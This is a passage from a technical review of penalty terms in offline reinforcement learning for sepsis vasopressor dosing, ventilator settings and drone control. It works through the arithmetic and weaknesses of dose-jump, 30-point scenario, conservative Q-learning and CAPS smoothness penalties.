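so a Q-value of 23 adds 3λ₁ to the loss and a Q-value of 12 adds nothing. (Raghu and colleagues print |Q − 20| in place of |Q| − 20. An absolute value is never negative, so that version would pull every Q-value towards 20, even for dying patients. This is probably a misprint, since it contradicts their own description.) The term keeps Q-values within a sensible range, but it does not discourage jumps in dose, because two nearly equal Q-values inside that range can still swap places.

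### The penalty and the new state feature

The altered loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_{\text{target}}-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]+\lambda_1\max\big(|Q(s,a;\theta)|-20,0\big)+\lambda_2\max\big(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,0\big)$$

where V_change is the vasopressor dose that the agent recommends minus the dose at the previous step. The absolute value means that a rise and an equally large fall incur the same penalty. With five dose levels, only a move between level 0 and level 4 changes the dose by more than 0.75. The new term is therefore 0.036λ₂ for that move and zero for every other. Jia and colleagues do not give the value of λ₂. They tuned the settings of the training process by hand on the validation patients.

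The other alteration adds a feature to the state, the relative change in vasopressor dose from the previous step. An agent can respond sensibly to a penalty on changes only if its state includes the dose it is changing from, and it is unclear whether this agent's state did. Jia and colleagues list the vasopressors a patient has received among the original features. But Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022), who re-created the model with Jia's help, write in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* that the clinicians' doses are not features. If they are right, the new feature is zero both for a patient on a steady dose of 0 and for a patient on a steady dose of 0.786. The agent would have to infer from blood pressure and other signs for which of them the top dose would be a jump.

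### What changed in the recommendations

For each test patient, the team took the largest one-step change in vasopressor dose and counted the patients for whom it reached 0.786.

| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump of 0.786 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

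The number of patients with a jump fell by 77.5%, but was still three times the clinicians' number. (The journal version gives 60 patients for the clinicians instead of 57.) With 2,160 test patients, the sampling uncertainty is about ±2 percentage points for the original policy and ±1 for the modified policy, so the difference between them is not due to which patients happened to be in the test set.

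The values in the bottom row come from off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. According to Jia's thesis, the team fitted a model of how patients move from one state to the next, used it to predict what would happen when the agent departed from the clinicians' choice, and summed the discounted predicted rewards. By these estimates, the original policy is better than the clinicians by 3.74 points and the modified policy by 0.91, so the modifications removed about three quarters of the apparent benefit.

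That loss may not be real, because clinicians made the jump in fewer than 3% of test patients. The fitted model therefore probably had few examples to learn the jump's consequences from, and the original policy's high value depends partly on predictions about such jumps. Raghu and colleagues give a related warning about their own estimates, which used a different method. Their agent always picks a single action. When the clinician did something else, the record contains no outcome for the agent's choice, so the estimate has to rely on a model.

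Both teams also compared mortality with the gap between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. Jia and colleagues found that mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, and took this as a sign that the policy was valid. But this was true of both the modified policy and the original, which they considered hazardous, so the check cannot detect sudden changes in dose. The check is also weak because clinicians gave no vasopressor 85% of the time, so many of the cases in which agent and clinician agree are probably patients who were well enough not to need the drug.

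### The argmax problem

The agent recommends the dose with the highest Q-value (the argmax), and V_change depends on the network only through that choice. This matters because neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the training algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower it.

Suppose the previous dose was 0, and the Q-values are 12.0 for a dose of 0.786 and 11.8 for a dose of 0.27. The penalty is 0.036λ₂. If a small change in the parameters lowers the first Q-value to 11.99, the 0.786 dose still ranks highest and the penalty stays the same, so its gradient is zero. If the first Q-value drops below 11.8, the recommendation switches to 0.27 and the penalty drops to zero. The gradient is zero there too, and it is undefined at the switch itself. Increasing λ₂ doesn't help, because it multiplies a gradient of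 zero. TensorFlow, the software that the team used, passes no gradient through an argmax.

An agent trained on exactly the printed loss, from the same random start, would therefore learn the same policy whether λ₂ was 0 or 1,000. The penalty could still have influenced the result indirectly, for instance if the team compared trained agents by their total loss on the validation patients. That comparison would have favoured agents that made fewer sudden dose changes.

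The code may also differ from the formula. Jia and colleagues write that the term penalises "the output Q-values" when the recommended dose jumps, which suggests that it lowers the Q-value of the action that causes the jump. They do not explain how in either the 2020 paper or the journal version, but they have published their code, so readers can check which calculation produced the modified policy.

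There are simple ways to make such a term work. A designer can multiply the size of the excess by the Q-value of the recommended action, so that training pushes that Q-value down. Another option is to replace the argmax with probabilities that rise smoothly with the Q-values, and to penalise the average excess under those probabilities:

$$\lambda_2\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\max\big(|d_a-d_{\text{prev}}|-0.75,\,0\big),\qquad p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

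Here d is the vasopressor dose of an action. Even in a form that training can use, an excess of 0.036 gives a weak signal unless λ₂ is large. If the agent is evenly split between the top dose and one other, the gradient of this penalty with respect to the top dose's Q-value is 0.036 × 0.5 × 0.5 × λ₂, or 0.009λ₂. The squared error in the main part of the loss has a gradient of 2 when a Q-value is wrong by one point, and λ₂ would need to be about 220 for the penalty's gradient to match that.

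### Jumps just below the threshold

The threshold of 0.75 fits the team's stated aim of avoiding the maximum change of 0.786, but it leaves out jumps that are almost as large.

| Move between levels | Change in dose | Excess over 0.75 | Excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.286 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.746 | 0 | 0.246 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.651 | 0 | 0.151 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.516 | 0 | 0.016 |

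An agent that gives 0.04 at noon and 0.786 at four o'clock incurs no penalty, although the dose rises by 95% as much as in the penalised jump. The previous section showed that a threshold penalty tends to produce changes just below the threshold. An agent could likewise avoid this penalty by recommending a token dose before the highest one.

This would not show up in the reported counts, because the journal version puts every patient whose largest change was between 0 and 0.75 into a single group. Some of the 586 patients who no longer had a jump of 0.786 may have had a jump of 0.746 instead. Jia and colleagues plotted the largest change for every patient and describe the modified recommendations as much smoother overall, which is some evidence against a wholesale shift of this kind. A count of patients with changes above 0.5 would answer the question directly.

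Using medians adds a further error because the levels are wide. A clinician who raises the dose from 0.079 to 1.005 has increased it by 0.926, but the measure records a change of 0.746 and does not count it. A rise from 0 to 0.45 is less than half as large, but it is recorded as 0.786 and counted. A rise from 0.45 to 1.005 stays within level 4 and is recorded as no change. Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, argue that such coarse levels cause problems for both learning and evaluating a policy, and propose an agent that chooses from a continuous range of doses.

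Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would also penalise the agent for raising a deteriorating patient's dose from 0.27 to 0.786, even though the patient may need that increase.

### Other explanations for the fall

The modified agent recommended vasopressors 24% of the time, against 38% for the original. An agent that uses a drug less often has fewer occasions to start it at the top dose or stop it abruptly. If the number of patients with a jump had fallen only in proportion to vasopressor use, it would have gone from 756 to about 477. It fell to 170, so on this rough assumption lower use accounts for nearly half of the fall. Alternatively, dividing the number of patients with a jump by the percentage of time on vasopressors gives 19.9 for the original policy, 7.1 for the modified one and 3.8 for the clinicians. After this adjustment, the fall from the original policy to the modified one is 64%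 instead of 77.5%.

The calculation does not show why the agent used less of the drug. The penalty could have made the top dose less attractive, but the new state feature could also have reduced use. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested a sepsis agent of the same family on 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III, changing one design choice at a time. The agent recommended no vasopressor at 40% of time points when the state included the total dose of past treatment, but without that information it recommended vasopressors at every time point, usually at the second-highest of the four non-zero dose levels. Clinicians gave none at 84% of time points.

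Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent that does not know the dose history may overestimate the benefit of further treatment, because it cannot separate the effect of the current dose from the effect of earlier ones. Heavy treatment can do cumulative harm, and clinicians are less likely to give more of a drug to a patient who has already had a lot of it. The size of the effect may not carry over to Jia and colleagues' agent, because their feature records only the latest change in dose, not the total, and Lu and colleagues used one-hour steps and a different reward. Lu and colleagues' result still shows that information about past doses can greatly reduce an agent's use of vasopressors without a penalty in the loss.

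The new feature might also reduce jumps more directly. If patients tend to do badly after sharp changes in dose, an agent that can see recent changes could learn this from their SOFA scores, lactate levels and survival. If the team trained on the loss exactly as printed, the feature is more likely than the penalty to have caused the fall.

Chance in training is a third possibility. Neural networks start from random parameters, and Lu and colleagues found that agents with different random starts gave vasopressors in noticeably different patterns, even though their estimated values were similar. Other choices with no clinical meaning also had large effects. Replacing one standard type of network for summarising a patient's history (an LSTM) with another (a GRU) cut the share of time points without vasopressors from 40% to 23%. This drop of 17 percentage points is larger than the 14-point difference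 between Jia and colleagues' original and modified policies. Lengthening the time step from one hour to four cut the share from 40% to 29%, although the clinicians' own share also fell, from 84% to 74%, because a longer interval is more likely to contain some treatment.

The original agent's design has also produced different policies in different studies. Raghu and colleagues report that their policy gave vasopressors sparingly, as the clinicians did, except in the sickest patients. Jia and colleagues' version, which used a different definition of survival and one fewer feature, gave them two and a half times as often as the clinicians did. Jia and colleagues report only one original policy and one modified policy, so their comparison does not show how much the 35% figure would vary if they retrained the original agent. Lu and colleagues' study does not show this either, because they did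 not count jumps.

A fairly small experiment would separate these explanations by training four kinds of agent (with neither change, the feature only, the penalty only, and both), each from several random starts. If the penalty-only agents made at least as many jumps as those with neither change, the printed formula would be the obvious thing to suspect. The 2020 study covered two of these four cases and reported one policy for each.

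### Recommendations for patients the agent did not treat

All the test patients received the doses their clinicians chose. At each step, the team gave the agent the patient's recorded state and noted what it would have recommended. The agent's recommendation at noon therefore had no effect on the patient's recorded state at four o'clock.

This method can hide jumps. Suppose the agent recommends 0.786 at noon, but the clinician gives nothing. At four o'clock the patient's blood pressure is still low and the agent recommends 0.786 again, so its recommendations appear steady. If the patient had received 0.786 at noon, the blood pressure might have recovered and the agent might have recommended stopping the drug, a drop of 0.786. The method can also create jumps. A patient's condition may swing under the clinicians' treatment, and the agent's recommendations may swing with it, even though the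 agent's own dosing would have kept the patient stable. The 8% figure therefore does not estimate how many patients would experience a jump if the agent controlled the dose.

Jia and colleagues intend the agent to advise a doctor, who decides the dose, so the patient's state is the product of doctors' choices. The relevant change is therefore the difference between the agent's recommendation and the patient's current dose. The penalty appears to use this difference, since the previous doses in the training data are the clinicians'. For the test results, however, the papers mention only the largest one-step change for each patient, which could equally mean the difference between two consecutive recommendations. These two measures can differ. If a patient is on 0.786 and the agent recommends 0 at noon and again at four o'clock, the recommendation has not changed, but a doctor who followed it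 at either time would stop a high dose at once.

### The penalty's place in the safety case

The journal version treats the penalty as one safeguard among several. In the proposed workflow, a doctor writes down a dose before seeing the agent's recommendation, then sees it and makes the final decision. A nurse gives the drug. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first, but Jia and colleagues chose the reverse order so that a later trial could measure how much the agent changes doctors' decisions. This order also gives the doctor an independent dose to compare with the agent's, for example when the agent recommends 0.786 for a patient on no vasopressor.

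A doctor may still accept bad advice because it comes from a computer. The team lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the nineteen causes of a sudden dose change. Other safeguards include alarms on the infusion pump, training, and nurses who raise concerns with the doctor. The team did not use a hard limit on each dose change, which would have prevented sudden changes but could also have blocked one that a collapsing patient needed.

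Jia and colleagues combined these safeguards in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. England's National Health Service requires one for health software. The top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is "controlled" rather than eliminated, because no treatment of such patients can be free of risk. This claim is divided into branches of smaller claims. They developed the branch on sudden changes in vasopressor dose and left those on fluids and other vasopressor hazards for later. Before any clinical trial, they intend to run the agent in a pilot study or in "silent mode", in which it makes recommendations that nobody acts on.

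In this argument, the penalty only has to bring sudden changes close to the clinicians' rate, and the team judged that the modified policy did so. However, the requirement does not define "close", and a regulator might not accept three times the clinicians' rate. The requirement applies to what the agent recommends, not how it came to recommend it, so the agent would meet it just as well if the new state feature caused most of the fall in sudden changes. The cause matters more to a designer who wants to copy the penalty into another system and expects a similar fall.

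The safety case also relies on evidence that the agent's advice makes clinical sense. Jia and colleagues fitted a simpler model to the agent's decisions and ranked patient features by their influence on whether the agent recommended a vasopressor. SOFA came first, and blood pressure and white blood cell count also ranked high. When Carey and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten agents built in the same way, the rankings varied so much that the team concluded the method was not useful here. A sensible ranking for one agent is therefore weak evidence about another, even one trained with identical settings.

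Carey and colleagues tested whether the agent treats maternal sepsis, which arises during or after pregnancy, differently from other sepsis. They compared 74 maternal patients with 370 others of similar age and the same sex, and the agent's recommendations for the two groups were similar. In the comparison group, only 20% of its recommendations were for no vasopressor, whereas Jia and colleagues' modified policy recommended none 76% of the time. The two figures may not be comparable, because the patients' mean age was 32, much younger than is typical for sepsis, and Carey and colleagues describe the 20% as a share of patients, not of time. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the re-created agent behaves differently from the one in the 2020 study. Carey and colleagues did not report jumps in dose, so the fall from 35% to 8% remains unconfirmed.

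## Penalties on extreme actions and on untested actions

An agent can recommend an extreme dose because the reward does not penalise the danger, or because the agent overestimates the dose's Q-value when the records hold few examples of it. A penalty in the reward can correct the first fault. The second needs a term that acts directly on the Q-values, because the records contain no reward to adjust for a dose that nobody gave.

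### Four hazardous scenarios and a 30-point penalty

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used the reward to penalise the AI Clinician for dangerous doses. The AI Clinician is a sepsis agent from Imperial College London, and its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. According to the University of York's account of the project, Jia had noticed that no fixed rule stopped the agent from making obviously dangerous decisions.

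The team used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four scenarios. The pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

| | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition arose | Times clinicians took the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
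| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (above 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose (above 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

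In scenarios A and C the extreme action is to give little or nothing. A penalty on large doses would miss both.

Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward at every step in the training data where a clinician had taken one of these decisions, then retrained the agent. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy.

| | Unsafe decisions among 984,269 |
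|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 (2.2%) |
| Original agent | 20,079 (2.0%) |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 (1.9%) |

The paper's headline result is that the retrained agent made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians. More than half of that difference existed before anyone added a penalty. The fall from the original agent to the retrained one, which is the better measure of what the penalty did, is 1,150 decisions, or about 6%. (The four clinician counts in the first table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fall under two scenarios, or one figure may be a slip. Either way, the comparison between the two agents is unaffected.)

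A 6% fall is small for a penalty aimed at decisions that the team considered obviously dangerous. One possible reason is that Scenario A applies only if the patient gets no vasopressor at all, so an agent can avoid the penalty by recommending a token dose. The retrained agent did recommend low vasopressor doses more often, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a likely attempt to correct untreated low blood pressure. The counts cannot show whether those doses were large enough to help.

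The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues caution that this estimate depends on the reward, and that adding penalties to the reward should lower it. By a rough calculation, if 1.9% of decisions lose 30 points each, the average loss over 16 decisions is about 9 points. The penalties alone could therefore explain nearly all of the drop, even if just as many patients survived. Scoring both policies with the original reward would show whether the retrained agent gave up any expected survival.

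### Why some "unsafe" decisions may have been right

Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, and central venous pressure is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient needs. Festor and colleagues therefore compared the original agent with clinicians over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The original agent made fewer unsafe decisions in scenarios A, B and D, with no significant difference in C. The penalty still depends on a fixed threshold, so the agent loses 30 points for leaving a patient with a pressure of 54 untreated but none if the pressure is 56.

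Clinicians took the unsafe decision in more than half of the cases in scenario A, and it is unlikely that all of these were mistakes. To look for reasons, the team trained models to predict these decisions from the patients' features. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation, perhaps because those patients were well enough to tolerate it. The data probably also include some dying patients for whom doctors had stopped active treatment, although the team tried to exclude them. In scenario B, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example when arteries in the brain go into spasm after a bleed.

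Other unsafe decisions look more like errors. Sicker patients were more likely to be on the highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure, and Festor and colleagues suggest that staff may have left them on it by mistake. The penalty treats all these cases alike, so if the reason for an unusual decision is missing from the agent's state, the agent learns to avoid that decision even for the patients who need it.

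### Why untested doses can look best

During training, Festor and colleagues' penalty applies only where a clinician made the dangerous decision. If no clinician ever gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the data contain no step from which to subtract 30 points, and the agent's Q-value for that dose is a guess extrapolated from other cases.

Some of these guesses are too high and others too low, but the errors do not cancel, because the agent recommends the dose with the highest Q-value and so tends to pick one it has overestimated. The training target also uses the highest Q-value at the next step, which passes the error back to earlier decisions. An agent that could experiment would try the dose, see a poor result and lower its estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent learning from fixed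 records cannot make this correction.

### Deriving the conservative penalty

Conservative Q-learning, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the critic loss. They call its weight α; here it is λ. The ordinary loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where D is the recorded data and y is the training target.

Kumar and colleagues first add the average Q-value of actions drawn from some distribution μ:

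$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Training minimises the loss, so this term pushes Q-values down. For recorded actions, the squared error pulls their Q-values back towards their targets. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, describes these actions as "anchored". The squared error does not do this for untested actions, so their Q-values fall.

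This also lowers the values of recorded actions more than necessary, so the next step is to subtract their average:

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

This correction weakens the guarantee. With only the first term and a large enough λ, every Q-value is at or below its true value. With both terms, Kumar and colleagues can guarantee this only for the policy's average value in each state, and the Q-value of an individual recorded action may be too high.

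It remains to choose μ. The actions that most need pushing down are those with the highest Q-values, so μ should favour them. Kumar and colleagues choose the μ that maximises the average Q-value plus the entropy of μ, a measure of randomness that keeps μ from settling on a single action. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

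In one state, the derivative of this penalty with respect to a single Q-value is

$$\lambda\,\big(p(a\mid s)-\beta(a\mid s)\big)$$

where p is the probability that μ gives the action and β is the share of similar recorded cases in which clinicians chose it. The penalty lowers the Q-value of an action that the agent favours more than clinicians did, and raises it if the agent favours the action less.

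### Three doses, one of them untested

Suppose that, for a certain kind of patient, clinicians gave no vasopressor half of the time and a dose of 0.27 the other half, and never gave 0.786. The recorded cases give targets of 10 for no drug and 11 for 0.27. The network's estimate for 0.786 is 12, so without a penalty the agent recommends this untried dose.

At these values, p is 0.09 for no drug, 0.24 for 0.27 and 0.67 for 0.786. Subtracting the clinicians' shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives −0.41, −0.26 and +0.67. Training therefore raises the first two Q-values and lowers the third. With λ = 0.5, a step size of 1 and fixed targets, the Q-values change as follows:

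| | No drug | 0.27 | 0.786 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.00 | 11.00 | 12.00 |
| After 1 step | 10.21 | 11.13 | 11.67 |
| After 4 steps | 10.32 | 11.12 | 10.95 |
| Long run | 10.16 | 10.84 | Keeps falling, ever more slowly |

After four steps, the agent recommends 0.27. The recorded doses end within 0.2 of their targets. In a real network the Q-values share parameters, so lowering one also changes the others, and the result is less tidy than in this example.

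The conservative Q-learning penalty would have done the same if 0.786 had been the best treatment, and it would have raised the Q-values of the recorded doses even if they had been harmful. In scenario A, clinicians left low pressure untreated more than half the time. Conservative Q-learning therefore favours that decision, while the 30-point penalty discourages it.

### What the penalty did in ventilation studies

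Mechanical ventilators are a clear test case because doctors have well-established safe ranges for the settings. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) trained agents on hospital records with and without the conservative penalty. The agent trained without it often recommended breaths of more than 15 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight, above the usual range of 4 to 8, while most recommendations from the agent trained with it were between 5 and 7.5.

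Overestimation is the likely cause. The highest possible return in that study was 1, but without the penalty the average estimated value was above 1, and higher still for patients with at least one very unusual measurement. With the penalty, the estimates stayed below 1 for both groups.

*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of such settings by running several policies on 98 digital twins, computer models of the heart and lungs calibrated on patients from a hospital in Aachen. Each policy had to keep blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure within set limits.

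| Policy | All limits met | Value estimated from records |
|---|---|---|
| No conservative penalty | 22% | Not reported, because of overestimation |
| Plain conservative Q-learning | 35% | 0.79 |
| Clinicians | 44% | 0.46 |
| Adaptive conservative Q-learning | 48% | 0.87 |

The conservative penalty helped, but the plain version still did worse than the clinicians' policy in the simulation, even though its value estimated from records was far higher than theirs. A designer relying on that estimate would have chosen the plain version over the clinicians' policy. The adaptive version's 4-point lead is weak evidence because it amounts to about four of the 98 simulated patients.

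The adaptive version multiplies λ by a factor that grows exponentially with the network's uncertainty about the patient. Yu and colleagues also gave this agent a summary of the patient's history and another regularisation term, so the gain over the plain version may not come from the adaptive weight.

Because the conservative term is only a penalty, an agent can still choose an untested action if its overestimated value is high enough. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by limiting the agent to the 1,870 combinations of six ventilator settings that occur in the records, out of 26,880 possible. But a combination that suited one patient remains available for every patient, and Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may still propose unsafe actions that clinicians took.

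They also show why a plot of recommended settings can mislead. Their agents' breath volumes had much the same overall distribution as the clinicians', but a model that accounted for the patient's state showed large mismatches. The same objection applies to Kondrup and colleagues' comparison, because an agent can use normal settings in normal proportions and still give them to the wrong patients.

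### What it did in sepsis studies

In sepsis, the conservative penalty can raise doses as well as lower them. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) added the penalty, with a weight of 0.1, to the agent design of Raghu and colleagues. The original agent gave low vasopressor doses even to the sickest patients, for whom there were few records. With the penalty, the agent gave these patients high doses, as clinicians did. Kaushik and colleagues based this comparison on plots and did not estimate the value of either policy.

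Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, separated medical danger from lack of data in a single experiment. Their agents chose any dose in a continuous range and learned from a model of how patients respond. One limit required adequate blood oxygen and urine output. Another, the "guardian", kept the agent close to combinations of patient state and dose that appear in the records. (Both are constraints, not penalties with a fixed weight.)

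| Policy | Change in vasopressor dose over time |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 4.34 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 4.18 |
| Medical limits only | 50.5 |
| Medical limits and guardian | 4.34 |

With medical limits alone, the agent changed the vasopressor dose almost twelve times as much as clinicians did. The model predicted acceptable oxygen and urine output for treatments on which it had no data. Adding the guardian reduced the changes to the clinicians' level, although the method did not penalise changes in dose. Sudden changes can therefore result from overestimated Q-values, in which case a penalty on dose jumps would not correct the overestimates.

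Yan and colleagues also criticise conservative Q-learning for limiting actions but not the states they lead to. A series of doses that are each common can still put a patient in a condition that the records barely cover. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen once the policy is in use.

Penalising unfamiliar actions through the reward works less well. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, reduces the reward of each recorded step according to its distance from the ten most similar steps. With this penalty, the average gap between the sepsis agent's vasopressor dose and the clinicians' rose from 0.496 to 0.572, and the agent's agreement with clinicians on extreme actions fell from 98.4% to 97.9%. The differences are small, but their direction makes sense because only recorded steps have a reward. The penalty therefore applies to unusual actions that clinicians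 took and doesn't directly discourage actions that none of them took.

### When the unusual dose is the right one

A patient with a brain haemorrhage may need the highest vasopressor dose despite a mean arterial pressure of 100. This is scenario B, so the penalty of Festor and colleagues subtracts 30 points. The agent should still recommend the dose if the expected benefit exceeds 30 points. A designer can also add the diagnosis to the state and exempt such patients, because the rule is explicit and a doctor can read it.

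Conservative Q-learning has no rule to amend, and its effect depends on how rare the dose is. In the three-dose example, training settles where

$$Q(s,a)=y-\lambda\left(\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Now suppose that clinicians gave a dose of 0.786 to 2% of these patients, with excellent results, and split the rest evenly between the other two doses. The targets are 10, 11 and 14.

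| λ | No drug | 0.27 | 0.786 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 14.00 |
| 0.1 | 10.07 | 11.03 | 11.47 |
| 0.5 | 10.23 | 10.94 | 9.86 |

At λ = 0.1, the best dose still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 3 points to less than half a point. At λ = 0.5, it ranks last. The formula uses the share of patients who received the dose, not their number, so the penalty is the same for 2% of a million patients as for 2% of a thousand. To benefit from more data, a designer has to lower λ. Kumar and colleagues' theory supports doing so, since the weight needed for their guarantee falls as the amount of data grows.

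Experiments on simulated robots are consistent with this arithmetic. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed records of expert and random behaviour, and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random behaviour rose and good actions became rarer. The adaptive weight of Yu and colleagues could worsen the problem for patients with rare conditions, because it is strongest where the network is least certain, which is likely to include these patients.

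If nobody has ever given the right dose, the agent cannot learn it from the records. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of that dose, and Yousuf and colleagues' method removes it from the options if that combination appears nowhere in the data. The 30-point penalty leaves the dose available if it falls outside the four scenarios, but any recommendation of it would be a guess, and the agent would recommend a harmful untested dose just as readily.

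## Penalties that make a policy's actions smooth

A smoothness penalty penalises the difference between two actions that a policy chooses at consecutive moments or in nearly identical states. Unlike the penalties on extreme and untested actions, it needs no definition of a dangerous dose and no record of what clinicians did. Robotics researchers developed most of these penalties, because a robot's controller acts many times a second and constant small reversals wear out its motors.

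### What oscillation costs

Neuroflight is a neural-network controller that turns a pilot's commands into motor signals for a four-rotor drone. It flew accurately, but its motor signals oscillated so fast that the motors could overheat, and only a handful of the trained agents were fit to fly. In test flights by Mysore and colleagues, the best of these agents drew 22.87 amps, while a conventional controller with a fixed formula drew 8.07 amps and followed the pilot's commands about equally well.

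*Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that simulated motors can usually deliver any torque at any moment, so a policy trained on them learns abrupt commands that real motors cannot carry out. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) adds that real motors also respond at a limited speed. The real robot therefore moves differently from the simulated one, and the policy may lose control of it.

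### The CAPS penalty and the drone flights

In 2020, Mysore and colleagues proposed CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which most later methods either extend or use for comparison. It subtracts two terms from the actor's objective J:

$$J-\lambda_T\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

The temporal term, with weight λ_T, promotes *temporal smoothness* by penalising differences between the actions in consecutive states, like the actor-loss penalty in the first section. The spatial term, with weight λ_S, promotes *spatial smoothness*, meaning similar actions in nearby states. It penalises differences between the action in the current state and the action in a state s̄, which is the current state plus random noise. The amount of noise should match the expected measurement error. For a patient whose blood pressure reads 60, the temporal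 term would compare the doses at noon and four o'clock, and the spatial term would compare the doses for readings of 60 and 61.

Mysore and colleagues trained ten drone controllers with each version of the penalty and flew them.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000, simulated | Smoothness score × 1,000, in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
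| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| Both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

With both terms, the drone drew 79% less current than under Neuroflight, and the paper's claim of almost 80% less power is based on this figure. The drone also followed commands less closely, though Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight.

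The two controllers differed in their rewards as well as in the penalty. Neuroflight learned from an elaborate reward meant to produce smooth control, whereas the CAPS agents learned from the tracking error and a minimum-thrust term. The 79% therefore measures the effect of the whole new training method. The only cleaner comparison is in simulation. Agents trained there on tracking error alone followed commands about as well with CAPS as without it, but their motor signals were far smoother with it.

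The original argument for using both terms also came from these flights. Agents with only the temporal term were smooth in simulation but about twenty times less smooth in the air. Agents with only the spatial term tracked poorly, and their motor signals clustered in distinct bands. From simulation to flight, the smoothness score worsened eightfold with both terms and eighteenfold with only the spatial term, so these flights do not show that a spatial term by itself protects a policy from the change to real hardware.

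### Movement of the state and noise in the sensors

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, attribute fluctuating actions to two causes: noise in the observations, and a policy that is not smooth. Ahn and colleagues use this idea to show what each kind of smoothness controls. Suppose the policy receives the true state s plus sensor noise ε. Let J_μ be the table of sensitivities, which gives the change in each action per unit change in each observed variable. Then

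$$\left\lVert\frac{da}{dt}\right\rVert\;\le\;\left\lVert J_\mu\frac{ds}{dt}\right\rVert+\lVert J_\mu\rVert\left\lVert\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\right\rVert$$

Temporal smoothness keeps the policy's response to the state's real movement small. Limiting its largest possible response to a change in noise requires spatial smoothness, which means low sensitivity in every direction, because noise can point in any direction.

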